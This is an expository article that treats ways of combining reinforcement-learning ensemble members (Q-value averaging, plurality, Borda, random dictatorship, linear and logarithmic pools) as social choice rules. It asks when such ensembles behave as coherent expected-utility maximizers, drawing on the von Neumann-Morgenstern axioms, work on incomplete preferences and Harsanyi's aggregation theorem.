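# Action voting, value averaging and policy mixtures in reinforcement-learning ensembles as social choice rules

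## Background on trained agents, ensembles and social choice rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Because training is noisy, two agents trained on the same task seldom end up identical, so researchers often train several and combine them. The trained agents, called members, and the rule that turns their outputs into one action together form an ensemble. The rule might average the members' estimates of how good each action is, count their votes, follow one member at random, or multiply the probabilities that the members give to each action.

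Like an ensemble of agents, a group of people often has to settle on one course of action. Social choice theory, a field between economics and political science, studies the procedures people use to do this, and most of the procedures that engineers have tried on ensembles are old voting rules or close variants of them. This correspondence is useful because social choice theory includes theorems about what each rule can guarantee. Some of them bear on whether a group that follows the rule still acts like a coherent expected-utility maximizer, meaning an agent whose choices maximize the expectation of one fixed utility function over outcomes.

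### States, policies and values

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of the agent's possible states, and A is the set of its possible actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring how it got there.

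A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in every state. What a policy earns on average is its expected return:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over randomness in the environment and in the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

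The Q-value asks the same question about a single action. It is the expected discounted sum of reward after taking action a in state s and then following a stated policy π:

Q(s, a) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], given s₀ = s, a₀ = a, and π from then on

An equivalent form is Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. A Q-value therefore always depends on how the agent acts later, much as a chess sacrifice is worth more to a player who knows how to follow it up.

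Members almost never have exact Q-values. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the task, the agent must learn a policy that approximately maximizes long-term reward from noisy samples, without an accurate description of its environment. Q-learning, the best-known method, starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them after every step. When action a in state s yields reward r and leads to s′, the update is

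new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × the highest Q-value in s′ )

where the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The "highest Q-value in s′" means that the agent is estimating returns on the assumption that it will act as well as possible afterwards. Two members with different starting numbers, or different samples, will hold different estimates after any finite amount of training.

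To get from Q-values to behaviour, an agent can be greedy and take the action with the highest Q-value. The Boltzmann policy (or softmax policy) is a softer alternative:

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a)/τ ) / Σ_b exp( Q(s, b)/τ )

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in Q-value affect the probabilities. If two actions have Q-values 1 and 0, the better action gets probability 0.73 at τ = 1, 0.52 at τ = 10, and more than 0.9999 at τ = 0.1. Only differences between Q-values matter, so adding 100 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

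The symbol β has opposite meanings in different papers. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026), which uses the Boltzmann policy to describe noisy human decisions, writes β for the inverse temperature, so a high β means more consistent choice of the better action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) writes β for the temperature itself, so a high β means more random choice. *Beyond Imitation* also derives the Boltzmann policy as the solution to an optimization problem. Among all ways of randomizing in a state, it maximizes expected Q-value plus τ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are.

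The last of the basic notions describes what a policy does over its whole run. Its occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr( sₜ = s, aₜ = a )

The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries sum to 1, so d works like a time budget across everything the agent could be doing. Expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

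J(π) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a) / (1 − γ)

The return is linear in d, so an occupancy measure halfway between those of two policies has a return halfway between theirs, whatever the reward function. *AutoQD* (2025), a paper on generating diverse behaviours, notes that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one under standard assumptions. Dividing d(s, a) by its total over all actions in state s recovers the policy.

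### Rules for collective choice

A social choice rule is a function that takes several individuals' preferences over a set of alternatives and returns one alternative, or a lottery over alternatives. For ensembles, the alternatives are usually the actions available in the current state, and the rule is applied to the members' preferences again at every step.

Individuals could vote on whole policies instead. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider computing each individual's return from every deterministic policy, ranking the policies by return, and applying any voting rule. These rankings quickly become long, since three actions and ten states already give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies. They therefore replace rank with volume. They represent each policy as a point in the set of possible occupancy measures and define its "rank" for an individual as the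 share of that set's volume that the individual likes less.

Ordinal rules use only each voter's ranking of the alternatives. Many of them assign points. With m alternatives, each voter gives s₁ points to their first choice, s₂ to their second and so on, and the alternative with the highest total wins. Plurality uses the points (1, 0, …, 0), so only first choices count. The Borda rule uses (m − 1, m − 2, …, 1, 0), which gives an alternative one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot. Random dictatorship is also ordinal but doesn't use points. It picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice.

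Cardinal rules use the amount of utility each individual assigns to an alternative. The utilitarian rule, for example, chooses the alternative with the highest total utility across individuals. A voter who rates two alternatives at 5 and 4 casts the same ordinal ballot as one who rates them at 500 and 4, but the second voter affects the totals much more. Whether that is a strength depends on whether the numbers mean the same thing for every voter. Alamdari and colleagues object that they often do not. Doubling one individual's reward function leaves that individual's best policy unchanged but may change the best policy for the summed reward.

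Two further rules come from statistics and combine probability distributions. The linear pool is their weighted arithmetic average, Σ wᵢ pᵢ(a), with weights that sum to 1. The logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric average, ∏ pᵢ(a)^wᵢ, rescaled to sum to 1 over all actions. Applied to members' policies, each pool returns a lottery over actions. Both are cardinal, since they depend on how large the probabilities are.

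### Matching ensemble methods to voting rules

*Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (Wiering and van Hasselt, 2008) introduced four ways of combining ensemble members: majority voting, rank voting, Boltzmann addition and Boltzmann multiplication. The members came from five different learning algorithms, including Q-learning and an actor-critic method (which learns a policy alongside a separate estimate of value). The list omits averaging Q-values because an actor-critic agent's preference numbers are a different kind of quantity and cannot sensibly be added to Q-values, as van Hasselt (2011) explains in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*. Any member that has a policy can supply votes and action probabilities, including one that an engineer wrote by hand.

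In his thesis, Van Hasselt also describes the methods in election terms. He renames "majority voting" as plurality voting, because the winning action needs only the most votes, which may be well under half, and he identifies rank voting with the Borda count.

*Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) later formalized the mapping. It treats ensemble members as voters, actions as candidates, and each member's Q-values in the current state as its utilities. Its voting rules elect committees of any size, so choosing a single action means electing a committee of one.

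Proposition 1 covers the deterministic methods. When applied to the members' Q-values, plurality chooses the same action as majority voting, Borda the same as rank voting, and the sum of utilities the same as averaged Q-values. The proofs consist of writing out both sides and checking that they agree. When a committee has one seat, the Bloc rule, under which a voter supports as many candidates as there are seats, becomes plurality. In the same one-seat case, the Chamberlin-Courant rule, which scores a committee by each voter's favourite member of it, becomes Borda.

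Proposition 2 covers Boltzmann addition, which averages the ensemble members' Boltzmann probabilities and samples an action from the resulting distribution. Chourasia and Singla replace each member's Q-values with its Boltzmann probabilities and apply the sum rule again. Adding one seat to the committee of actions raises the winning score by the added action's probability, summed over the ensemble members. Dividing that increase by the number of members gives the action's probability under Boltzmann addition.

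Under Proposition 3, random dictatorship matches Bootstrapped Q-learning, which samples one member and follows its greedy action. The match needs an adjustment because random dictatorship ordinarily draws a new ballot at every election, while Bootstrapped Q-learning keeps the same member for a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish).

Their survey of methods includes Boltzmann multiplication, but none of the propositions do. Its counterpart is the logarithmic pool, as follows from the definitions. The table gives the whole mapping, where Qᵢ and πᵢ are the Q-values and policy of member i.

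| Ensemble method | What the ensemble does in a state | Social choice rule | Information used | Proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Q-values | Takes the action with the highest average Qᵢ | Utilitarian sum | Cardinal | 1 |
| Majority voting | Takes the action that is the first choice of most members | Plurality | Ordinal | 1 |
| Rank voting | Takes the action with the most ranking points | Borda | Ordinal | 1 |
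| One member sampled | Follows the greedy action of a random member | Random dictatorship | Ordinal | 3 |
| Boltzmann addition | Draws an action from the average of the πᵢ | Linear pool | Cardinal | 2 |
| Boltzmann multiplication | Draws an action from the rescaled product of the πᵢ | Logarithmic pool | Cardinal | none |

Published implementations do not always meet the conditions under which the last two rows hold exactly. In his thesis, van Hasselt uses the sum or product of the members' probabilities as a score in a second Boltzmann formula with its own temperature, which produces a lottery that matches neither pool. He prefers this second step, for its flexibility, to dividing the summed probabilities by the number of members, which would give the linear pool. A plain product also differs from a geometric average by an exponent, so it ranks the actions identically but concentrates more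 probability on the top-ranked action.

Chourasia and Singla call the sum of utilities "Majority Judgment", which is likely to mislead because the voting method of that name uses medians. "Utilitarian sum" is a safer term. Majority Judgment comes from Balinski and Laraki's *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007). Judges grade each candidate in a common language such as "Excellent" or "Good", and the candidate's majority-grade is the middle grade (the lower of the two middle ones when the number of judges is even). When two candidates tie, the procedure removes that grade from each and compares the middle of what remains. A candidate with grades 2, 9 and 10 beats one with 8, 8 and 8 under the median rule, 9 to 8, but loses under the sum, 21 to 24. Balinski and Laraki reject adding grades as "meaningless".

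Researchers have also treated learning procedures other than ensembles as elections. *Differential Voting* (2026) does this for the training of AI models on human feedback, where many people's judgements feed a single reward function, and equates the standard training objective with the Borda count. For ensembles, Song, Suganthan and colleagues list seven decision strategies in *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning* (2023), including voting, weighted sums and Boltzmann multiplication, but report finding no in-depth analysis of which strategy suits which situation.

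### A three-member example

A small case is enough to make the rules disagree. There is one state with three actions, L, M and R, and three members with these Q-values:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 6 |

Under plurality, each member votes for the action with its highest value. L gets two votes, R gets one and M gets none, so the ensemble plays L. Averaging gives 3.33 for L, 4 for M and 2 for R, so the ensemble plays M, an action that no member would have chosen alone. Plurality counts only first choices, so its result doesn't reflect that M is nearly as good as L for members 1 and 2 and far better than L for member 3.

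Neither answer is a mistake in arithmetic. Which one is better depends on where the numbers came from.

### Shared goals and different goals

In a same-goal ensemble, the members trained on one reward and differ only in their errors. If their Q-values all refer to the same later behaviour, each action has one true Q-value, and the members' numbers are several imperfect measurements of it. Combining them is then a statistical problem. Song and colleagues give the standard decomposition for an average of N estimates:

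expected squared error = bias² + variance/N + (1 − 1/N) × covariance

Bias is the members' average systematic error, variance is the average scatter of a single member, and covariance measures how much the errors of different members move together. If ten members have no bias, a variance of 1 and independent errors, their average has an expected squared error of 0.1. If the covariance is 0.5 instead, the expected squared error is 0.55, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.5 because averaging reduces only the errors that members don't share.

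Voting rules can also be used to find a right answer. *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects* applies three voting rules to people's estimates in ordering tasks, after converting numerical guesses into rankings. In that setting, each ballot is evidence, and the best rule is the one that most often recovers the right answer.

The members of a different-goal ensemble are trained on different rewards. Their Q-values can conflict even when all of them are perfectly accurate, and there is no hidden true value for an average to approach. *Policy Aggregation*, by Alamdari and colleagues, studies this case. Its individuals share the states, actions and transition probabilities of one environment but differ in what they value. The paper contrasts this with earlier research that treats every individual's reward function as a noisy copy of a single correct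 one. More data would bring those noisy copies together but would not reconcile individuals who value different things.

The standards for judging a social choice rule depend on whether the ensemble's members share a goal. Van Hasselt, whose members all pursue one reward, reviews the classic requirements for voting systems and sets aside the ban on dictators because "the ensemble does not have to be fair". That is right for his purposes, since following one member alone makes good use of the evidence if that member is known to be far more accurate than the rest. When members have different goals, however, a dictator's objective is the only one that counts. Van Hasselt also assumes that no member can gain by misreporting its preferences, which is a safe assumption when members share a goal but much less clearly so when they do not.

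Random dictatorship shows the reverse pattern. It is a wasteful way to pool measurements, because each decision is subject to one member's errors and ignores the others' evidence, although Chourasia and Singla found that it improves exploration during training. When members have different goals, it gives each one an equal chance of choosing the action and doesn't require comparing one member's units with another's.

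Averaging Q-values depends on the units of the members' rewards. Members trained on the same reward share a common scale. When members are trained on separate rewards, their Q-values have no common scale, so whoever averages them sets an exchange rate between the members' goals, either deliberately or by accepting the scales the rewards happened to have.

The three-member example can be either case. Suppose first that the members share a goal. Then L has one true value, which they estimate as 5, 5 and 0. If their errors are independent and similar in size, the average is a reasonable estimate and M is probably the better choice. If member 3's training failed, its 0 is worthless as evidence and L is probably right. Plurality picks L because it ignores how far member 3's estimate is from the others. Checking member 3 against more data could show whether its training failed.

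Now suppose the members have different goals. The 0 is no longer suspect, because L is worth nothing by member 3's reward. Moving from L to M lowers the value for members 1 and 2 by one unit each and raises it for member 3 by four. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a unit for member 3 compares with a unit for the other two, which cannot be determined by further training.

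## What makes an ensemble a coherent expected-utility maximizer

We can ask whether an ensemble chooses as one agent with one goal would, even when its members' goals have no common scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard result for a single decision-maker in 1947. Anyone whose preferences satisfy their four axioms chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function.

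### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Saying that an ensemble "prefers" lottery X to lottery Y means only that its rule picks X when both are available. To illustrate the axioms, this section treats L, M and R from the three-member example as outcomes. L is worth 5 to members 1 and 2 and 0 to member 3, M is worth 4 to each member, and R is worth 0 to members 1 and 2 and 6 to member 3.

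Completeness requires the ensemble to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. A rule that abandons the current plan only when no member objects does not rank L and M, because member 3 objects to L while members 1 and 2 object to M. This is different from indifference. An indifferent ensemble would switch from L to M as soon as M became slightly better for everyone, but members 1 and 2 would still veto the switch if M were worth 4.1 to each member.

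Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The usual defence is the money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* explains that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even when it knows beforehand which decisions it will face. Majority votes between pairs of actions can produce such cycles, though they don't in this example.

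Independence requires that if the ensemble prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to the same coin toss between Y and Z. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), someone who would rather have an apple than a banana shouldn't change their mind because the coin might land on chocolate instead.

A constraint alone can make an ensemble violate independence. Suppose the ensemble maximizes member 1's expected value, provided that member 3's expected value is at least 2. L fails this condition, so the ensemble prefers M. If each is mixed half and half with R, the mixture with L gives member 1 an expected value of 2.5 and member 3 an expected value of 3, while the mixture with M gives them 2 and 5. Both mixtures meet the condition, so the ensemble now prefers the one with L, reversing its earlier preference. Bowling and colleagues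 construct the same kind of reversal for constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent maximizes one reward subject to limits on others.

Continuity requires that if X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Consider an ensemble that ranks options by member 3's values and uses member 1's only to break ties. It ranks R above M above L. For member 3, M is worth 4, and a lottery that yields R with probability p and L otherwise has an expected value of 6p. The ensemble therefore prefers the lottery when p is above 2/3 and M when p is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the two are tied for member 3, but the lottery's expected value for member 1 is only 1.67, so the ensemble prefers M. The ensemble violates continuity because no value of p makes it indifferent between the lottery and M.

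Priority rules like this one satisfy the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying those three, even without continuity, can be represented by a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies the case where any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. No single-number reward can represent that preference, but a pair of numbers can. The paper also shows that optimal policies under such rules keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for single-number rewards, whereas optimal policies under constraints do not. An ensemble that gives safety absolute priority can therefore rank lotteries consistently, but it falls outside the definition of a coherent expected-utility maximizer.

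When all four axioms hold, the theorem guarantees a utility function u such that the ensemble always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The proof builds u by finding the probability at which the ensemble is indifferent between an option and a lottery over the best and worst options. For example, averaging Q-values ranks M above L above R, with sums of 12, 10 and 6. With u(M) = 1 and u(R) = 0, u(L) is 2/3, because the ensemble is indifferent between L and a lottery that gives M with probability 2/3 and R otherwise (2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 6 = 10). An observer could work this out from the ensemble's choices alone.

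Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary. They can be chosen separately for each member's utility function, so the theorem doesn't determine how many units of one member's utility equal one unit of another's when the members have different goals.

An expected-utility maximizer can also randomize only between actions that are tied for best. The expected utility of a lottery over actions is a weighted average of the actions' utilities, so including a worse action lowers it. With the utilities above, tossing a coin between M and L scores 0.83, while M alone scores 1. If the coin toss is optimal under some other utility function, M and L must have equal utility under that function, and the ensemble would lose nothing by always choosing one of them. The Boltzmann policy randomizes between unequal actions because its objective rewards entropy. Entropy is a property of the lottery and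 not of any outcome in it, so that objective is not an expected utility over outcomes.

### Why every policy maximizes some reward

Asking whether an ensemble maximizes a reward is pointless if any reward is allowed, because when the reward is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same return and are therefore optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identify this degeneracy as a key issue in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. One of their remedies, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it, is a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, though a simple reward of this kind may not be the right one.

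Demanding a unique optimum doesn't help either. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) make any deterministic policy uniquely optimal by defining a reward of +1 for the action it takes in each state and −1 for every other action. By this construction, a plurality ensemble maximizes a reward for following the plurality vote, and an ensemble that always played the action with the fewest votes would maximize its own reward just as well.

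Asking whether an ensemble maximizes expected utility is meaningful only under two restrictions. First, utility must depend on outcomes, or on the returns the members receive, and not on the act of following the ensemble's rule. Second, the same utility function must explain choices from different menus (sets of available actions) and in different environments.

Changing which actions are available can be enough to show that an ensemble's voting rule does not maximize expected utility. Suppose three of seven members rank L first, two rank M first, and two rank R first with M second. Plurality picks L when all three actions are available. Without R, M beats L by four votes to three. No fixed utilities for L and M explain both choices.

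Observing an agent in different environments can also help identify its reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. Many reward functions fit such an agent's behaviour in one environment, but observing it under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. Bowling and colleagues also treat the goal as separate from the environment, defining it as a preference over histories (sequences of observations and actions).

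### Three tests for an ensemble

These restrictions lead to three tests for any way of combining members:

- The lottery test: do the ensemble's choices among lotteries over outcomes or member returns satisfy the four axioms?
- The planning test: does one reward function, with one discount, explain the ensemble's behaviour in every state, so that it doesn't reverse its own plans?
- The Pareto test: does the ensemble respect ex ante Pareto, so that it never chooses an option when every member expects more from another one?

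"Ex ante" means before the outcome of any chance event is known. If the ensemble tosses a coin between L and R, the expected value is 2.5 for members 1 and 2 and 3 for member 3. M has an expected value of 4 for all three, so the coin toss fails the Pareto test. If the coin then lands on L, the result is good for members 1 and 2, but the decision to toss it still fails because the test uses the expected values before the toss.

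The Pareto test is less compelling when members disagree about probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 1 to member 1 on heads and 1 to member 2 on tails, while a safe option pays 0.6 to each. If each member assigns an 80% chance to its own side, both expect 0.8 from the bet and prefer it. Yet the bet pays 1 in total and the safe option pays 1.2, so no single probability of heads could justify both preferences. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) attaches the same caveat to Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of members' utilities from a Pareto condition.

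### When preferences over time reduce to one reward

The four axioms are not enough to pass the planning test. When they are applied to whole histories, they give each history a utility but no further structure, so the value of the next step could depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues point out that a step's reward can always be defined as the resulting change in utility. Computing that reward may require remembering the entire past.

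Their larger aim is to find the exact conditions for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already supplied part of the answer with a condition they call memorylessness. It requires that a shared past never affect the comparison of two futures. Together with the four axioms, it reduces the utility of a history to two numbers per transition:

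u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first transition, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is a reward, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows t. Under a stronger condition, additivity, every multiplier equals 1, which leaves a plain sum of rewards.

Bowling and colleagues replace both conditions with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting transition t in front of two histories multiply the difference in their values by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. If one history is worth 10 and another 5, and γ(t) = 0.9, the difference must become 4.5. They state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, without referring to utilities. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r(t) and discount γ(t) represent them in the form above, with γ(t) in place of m(t).

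Some reasonable-sounding goals fail these conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues discuss one of its examples, which has two states and two actions, and where the acceptable policies are exactly those that take different actions in the two states. Any Markov reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states also becomes optimal. An ensemble produces this behavior if its two members follow these two policies and it picks one member at random for each whole episode. Each member's policy is coherent, but no Markov reward makes only those two policies optimal.

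Members that discount the future at different rates cause a more damaging failure. In Pitis's example an agent chooses at every step between work and play. One objective pays 0.5 for play, with a discount factor of 0.5. The other pays 0.3 for work, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two returns gives:

| Plan | Summed value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
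| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same table and again chooses to play first, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans. It passes the lottery test because its preferences over plans satisfy the axioms at every moment, but it fails the planning test because it never carries out the plan it prefers.

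Pitis proves that no other weighting removes the problem. The proof assumes that the combined preference satisfies the four axioms, ranks tomorrow's plans the same way today and tomorrow, is indifferent whenever all members are, and gives every member some influence. When member 1 is indifferent between two policies and member 2 is not, any preference the ensemble has between them comes from member 2, so the ensemble must discount as member 2 does. Swapping the roles shows that it must also discount as member 1 does, which is impossible unless the two discount rates are equal.

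The simplest solution is to train all members with one discount factor, since the group can then have a Markov reward. Pitis's alternative keeps the different discount factors and lets the group's reward depend on the past, which adds one parameter per objective. In the work and play example, the agent has to keep a record that it has already had its day off.

### Committees that move only by unanimous consent

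An ensemble can also give every member a veto, so that it leaves its current plan only if at least one member expects to gain and none expects to lose. Its preferences are then incomplete, as with L and M. Conversely, any transitive pattern of preferences and gaps over finitely many options matches the behaviour of some ensemble with vetoes, provided it has enough members.

A similar result holds under uncertainty. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and obtains a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. A convex set includes every weighted average of its elements. Including these averages does not change what a committee unanimously prefers, because an option with higher expected utility for every member also has a higher weighted average.

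Nobody can pump money out of such a committee, since every change it accepts leaves each member at least as well off. The alignment researcher John Wentworth took this as a reason to doubt that groups of agents behave like single agents, with markets as his main example. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs the argument with two traders, Alice and Bob, at a price of three peppers per mushroom. The market accepts an offer of 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms if Alice owns nearly everything and refuses it if Bob does. The price is the same in both cases, so the market's choice depends on how wealth is divided between the traders, which an outsider can't see.

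Vetoes can also be wasteful. In the same dialogue, Alice would lose 1 pepper and Bob would gain 2 mushrooms in one trade, while Alice would gain 3 peppers and Bob would lose 2 mushrooms in another. Each vetoes the trade in which they would lose something. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers overall and could have given one to Bob, leaving each with one more pepper than before.

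A reinforcement-learning ensemble can lose out in the same way. Suppose that in one state, switching from L to M would change the members' returns by (−1, −1, +4), and that in another, equally important state, a different switch would change them by (+4, +4, −1). The members who would lose from each switch veto it, although making both would raise every member's return by 3. An ensemble that applies vetoes state by state can therefore fail the Pareto test, even though no member loses from a change it approved. Applying the vetoes to whole policies would avoid this particular failure.

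Wentworth's opponent in the dialogue replies that capable members would make side payments or commit in advance rather than pass up such gains. Suppose two trades are equally likely to arrive. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Agreeing in advance to accept either trade is worth about $500,000 to each member. Such agreements need terms of exchange, which can't be derived from the members' utilities because the units of utility are arbitrary. In the dialogue, the terms come from what the members consider fair. If the members apply the same terms to every decision, the group's preferences no longer have gaps.

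By 2023 Wentworth had moved towards this view. He and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies, which are worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* reports and disputes this claim. For example, an agent with a gap between L and M might swap L for M and then M for a slightly spoiled L. Its preferences permit each swap, yet it ends up worse off than it began. The essay proposes that the agent compare whole plans and avoid any that another available plan strictly dominates. Keeping the original L dominates ending with the spoiled one, so the agent never completes both swaps. The essay proves that a rule of this kind prevents sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty, without forcing the agent to fill in all its gaps.

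*There are no coherence theorems* also argues that the theorems usually cited here don't show that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, proved that satisfying the four axioms is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, but they didn't prove that an agent without complete preferences will choose dominated strategies.

The defenders of incomplete preferences are right on that narrow point, provided the agent plans ahead or remembers what it has turned down. But an ensemble that refuses the spoiled L only because it once held the original is responding to its history, so it passes the planning test only if the state includes that history. It still fails the lottery test because its preferences are incomplete. Trained members also don't bargain with one another unless an engineer gives them a way to do so, so whether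 the ensemble gets the joint gains depends on the rule its designer chose.

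## Averaging Q-values as weighted utilitarianism

Adding up the members' Q-values lets an ensemble make switches that raise the total return but that vetoes would block. With three members, it would make both a switch that changes their returns by (−1, −1, +4), which raises the total by 2, and one that changes them by (+4, +4, −1), which raises it by 7. Averaging leads to the same choices because it only divides every total by the number of members. The best-known argument that a coherent group must add in this way comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi had people and societies in mind, but his argument works for any members that have preferences over lotteries.

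### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so member i maximizes the expectation of some utility uᵢ.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy the axioms too, so the group maximizes the expectation of some utility U.
- The group respects ex ante Pareto. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses a strong form: if every member finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers A, so does the group.
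- The members and the group all assign the same probabilities.

It follows that U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, up to an added constant, with every weight positive. Harsanyi originally assumed only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that this weaker premise allows negative weights, which would make the group count a member's gain as a loss.

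Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also give a short proof for two members. Scale each member's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and write (a, b) for an outcome worth a to member 1 and b to member 2. Set U(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Toss X yields (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails.
- Toss Y yields (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails.

In both tosses, member 1 has an even chance of a or 0, and member 2 has an even chance of b or 0. Each member is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by Pareto the group is too. The group's expected utilities for the two tosses must then be equal, which gives U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b).

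We still need to find U(a, 0). Member 1 is indifferent between a utility of a for certain and a lottery that yields its best outcome with probability a and its worst otherwise. If member 2 gets 0 in every case, the group must also be indifferent, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). By the same argument, U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1). If we write w₁ for U(1, 0) and w₂ for U(0, 1), then U(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

The proof assumes that any outcome for one member can occur alongside any outcome for the other. This may not be true in a single environment, since there may be no policy that is best for member 1 and worst for member 2. The theorem holds without the assumption, but several sets of weights may then fit the group's preferences equally well.

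### Objections to the premises

People often violate the axioms in the first premise, but a trained member that maximizes expected return satisfies them by construction. The exceptions are members with absolute priorities, which violate continuity, and members with constraints, which violate independence.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to the group. *Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni, 1996) discusses a version of his example in which A and B have equal claims to one indivisible good. Giving it to A is exactly as good as giving it to B, yet tossing a coin for it seems better than giving it to either outright. An equally weighted sum of utilities can't reflect this, because each allocation has a total of 1, and so does the toss, which gives A and B an expected 0.5 each.

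Karni replies that the example shows a gap in Harsanyi's framework, which describes outcomes without describing how the group reached them. A mother with one ticket to Disney World may prefer to toss a coin in front of her two children rather than out of their sight because they care about how she decides, even though their chances are the same either way. If outcomes include the procedure that produced them, the group can value the open toss and still satisfy independence over lotteries between procedures.

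This reply works well for people but less well for ensembles, because a trained member's Q-values reflect how the ensemble reached its decision only if the member's reward does. An engineer could add a bonus for fair procedures to the ensemble's utility, but utility would then depend on following the ensemble's own rule, and any rule can be made to look coherent that way. It seems more accurate to say that such an ensemble violates independence. Karni describes a proposal by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal that drops independence and replaces the weighted sum with a quadratic function of the members' utilities that favours the even toss.

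Egalitarians object to the Pareto premise. Suppose that a coin toss gives 10 to one of two members and nothing to the other, while a safe option gives 4.9 to each. Both members expect 5 from the toss, so the premise requires the group to choose it, even though one member is certain to get nothing. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whom Greaves cites, argue against ex ante Pareto on the principle that one should decide as one would with full information. The usual answer is that a group which overrides its members' expectations makes all of them worse off by their own estimates. That answer is strong when the choice recurs, because each member averages about 5 over many independent tosses, but weaker when the decision is single and irreversible.

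Sen and Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that the result is utilitarianism. The theorem adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers built to represent choices between lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the two sums can rank outcomes differently if utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while a split of 10 and 0 gives 3.16, although total well-being is 10 in both cases.

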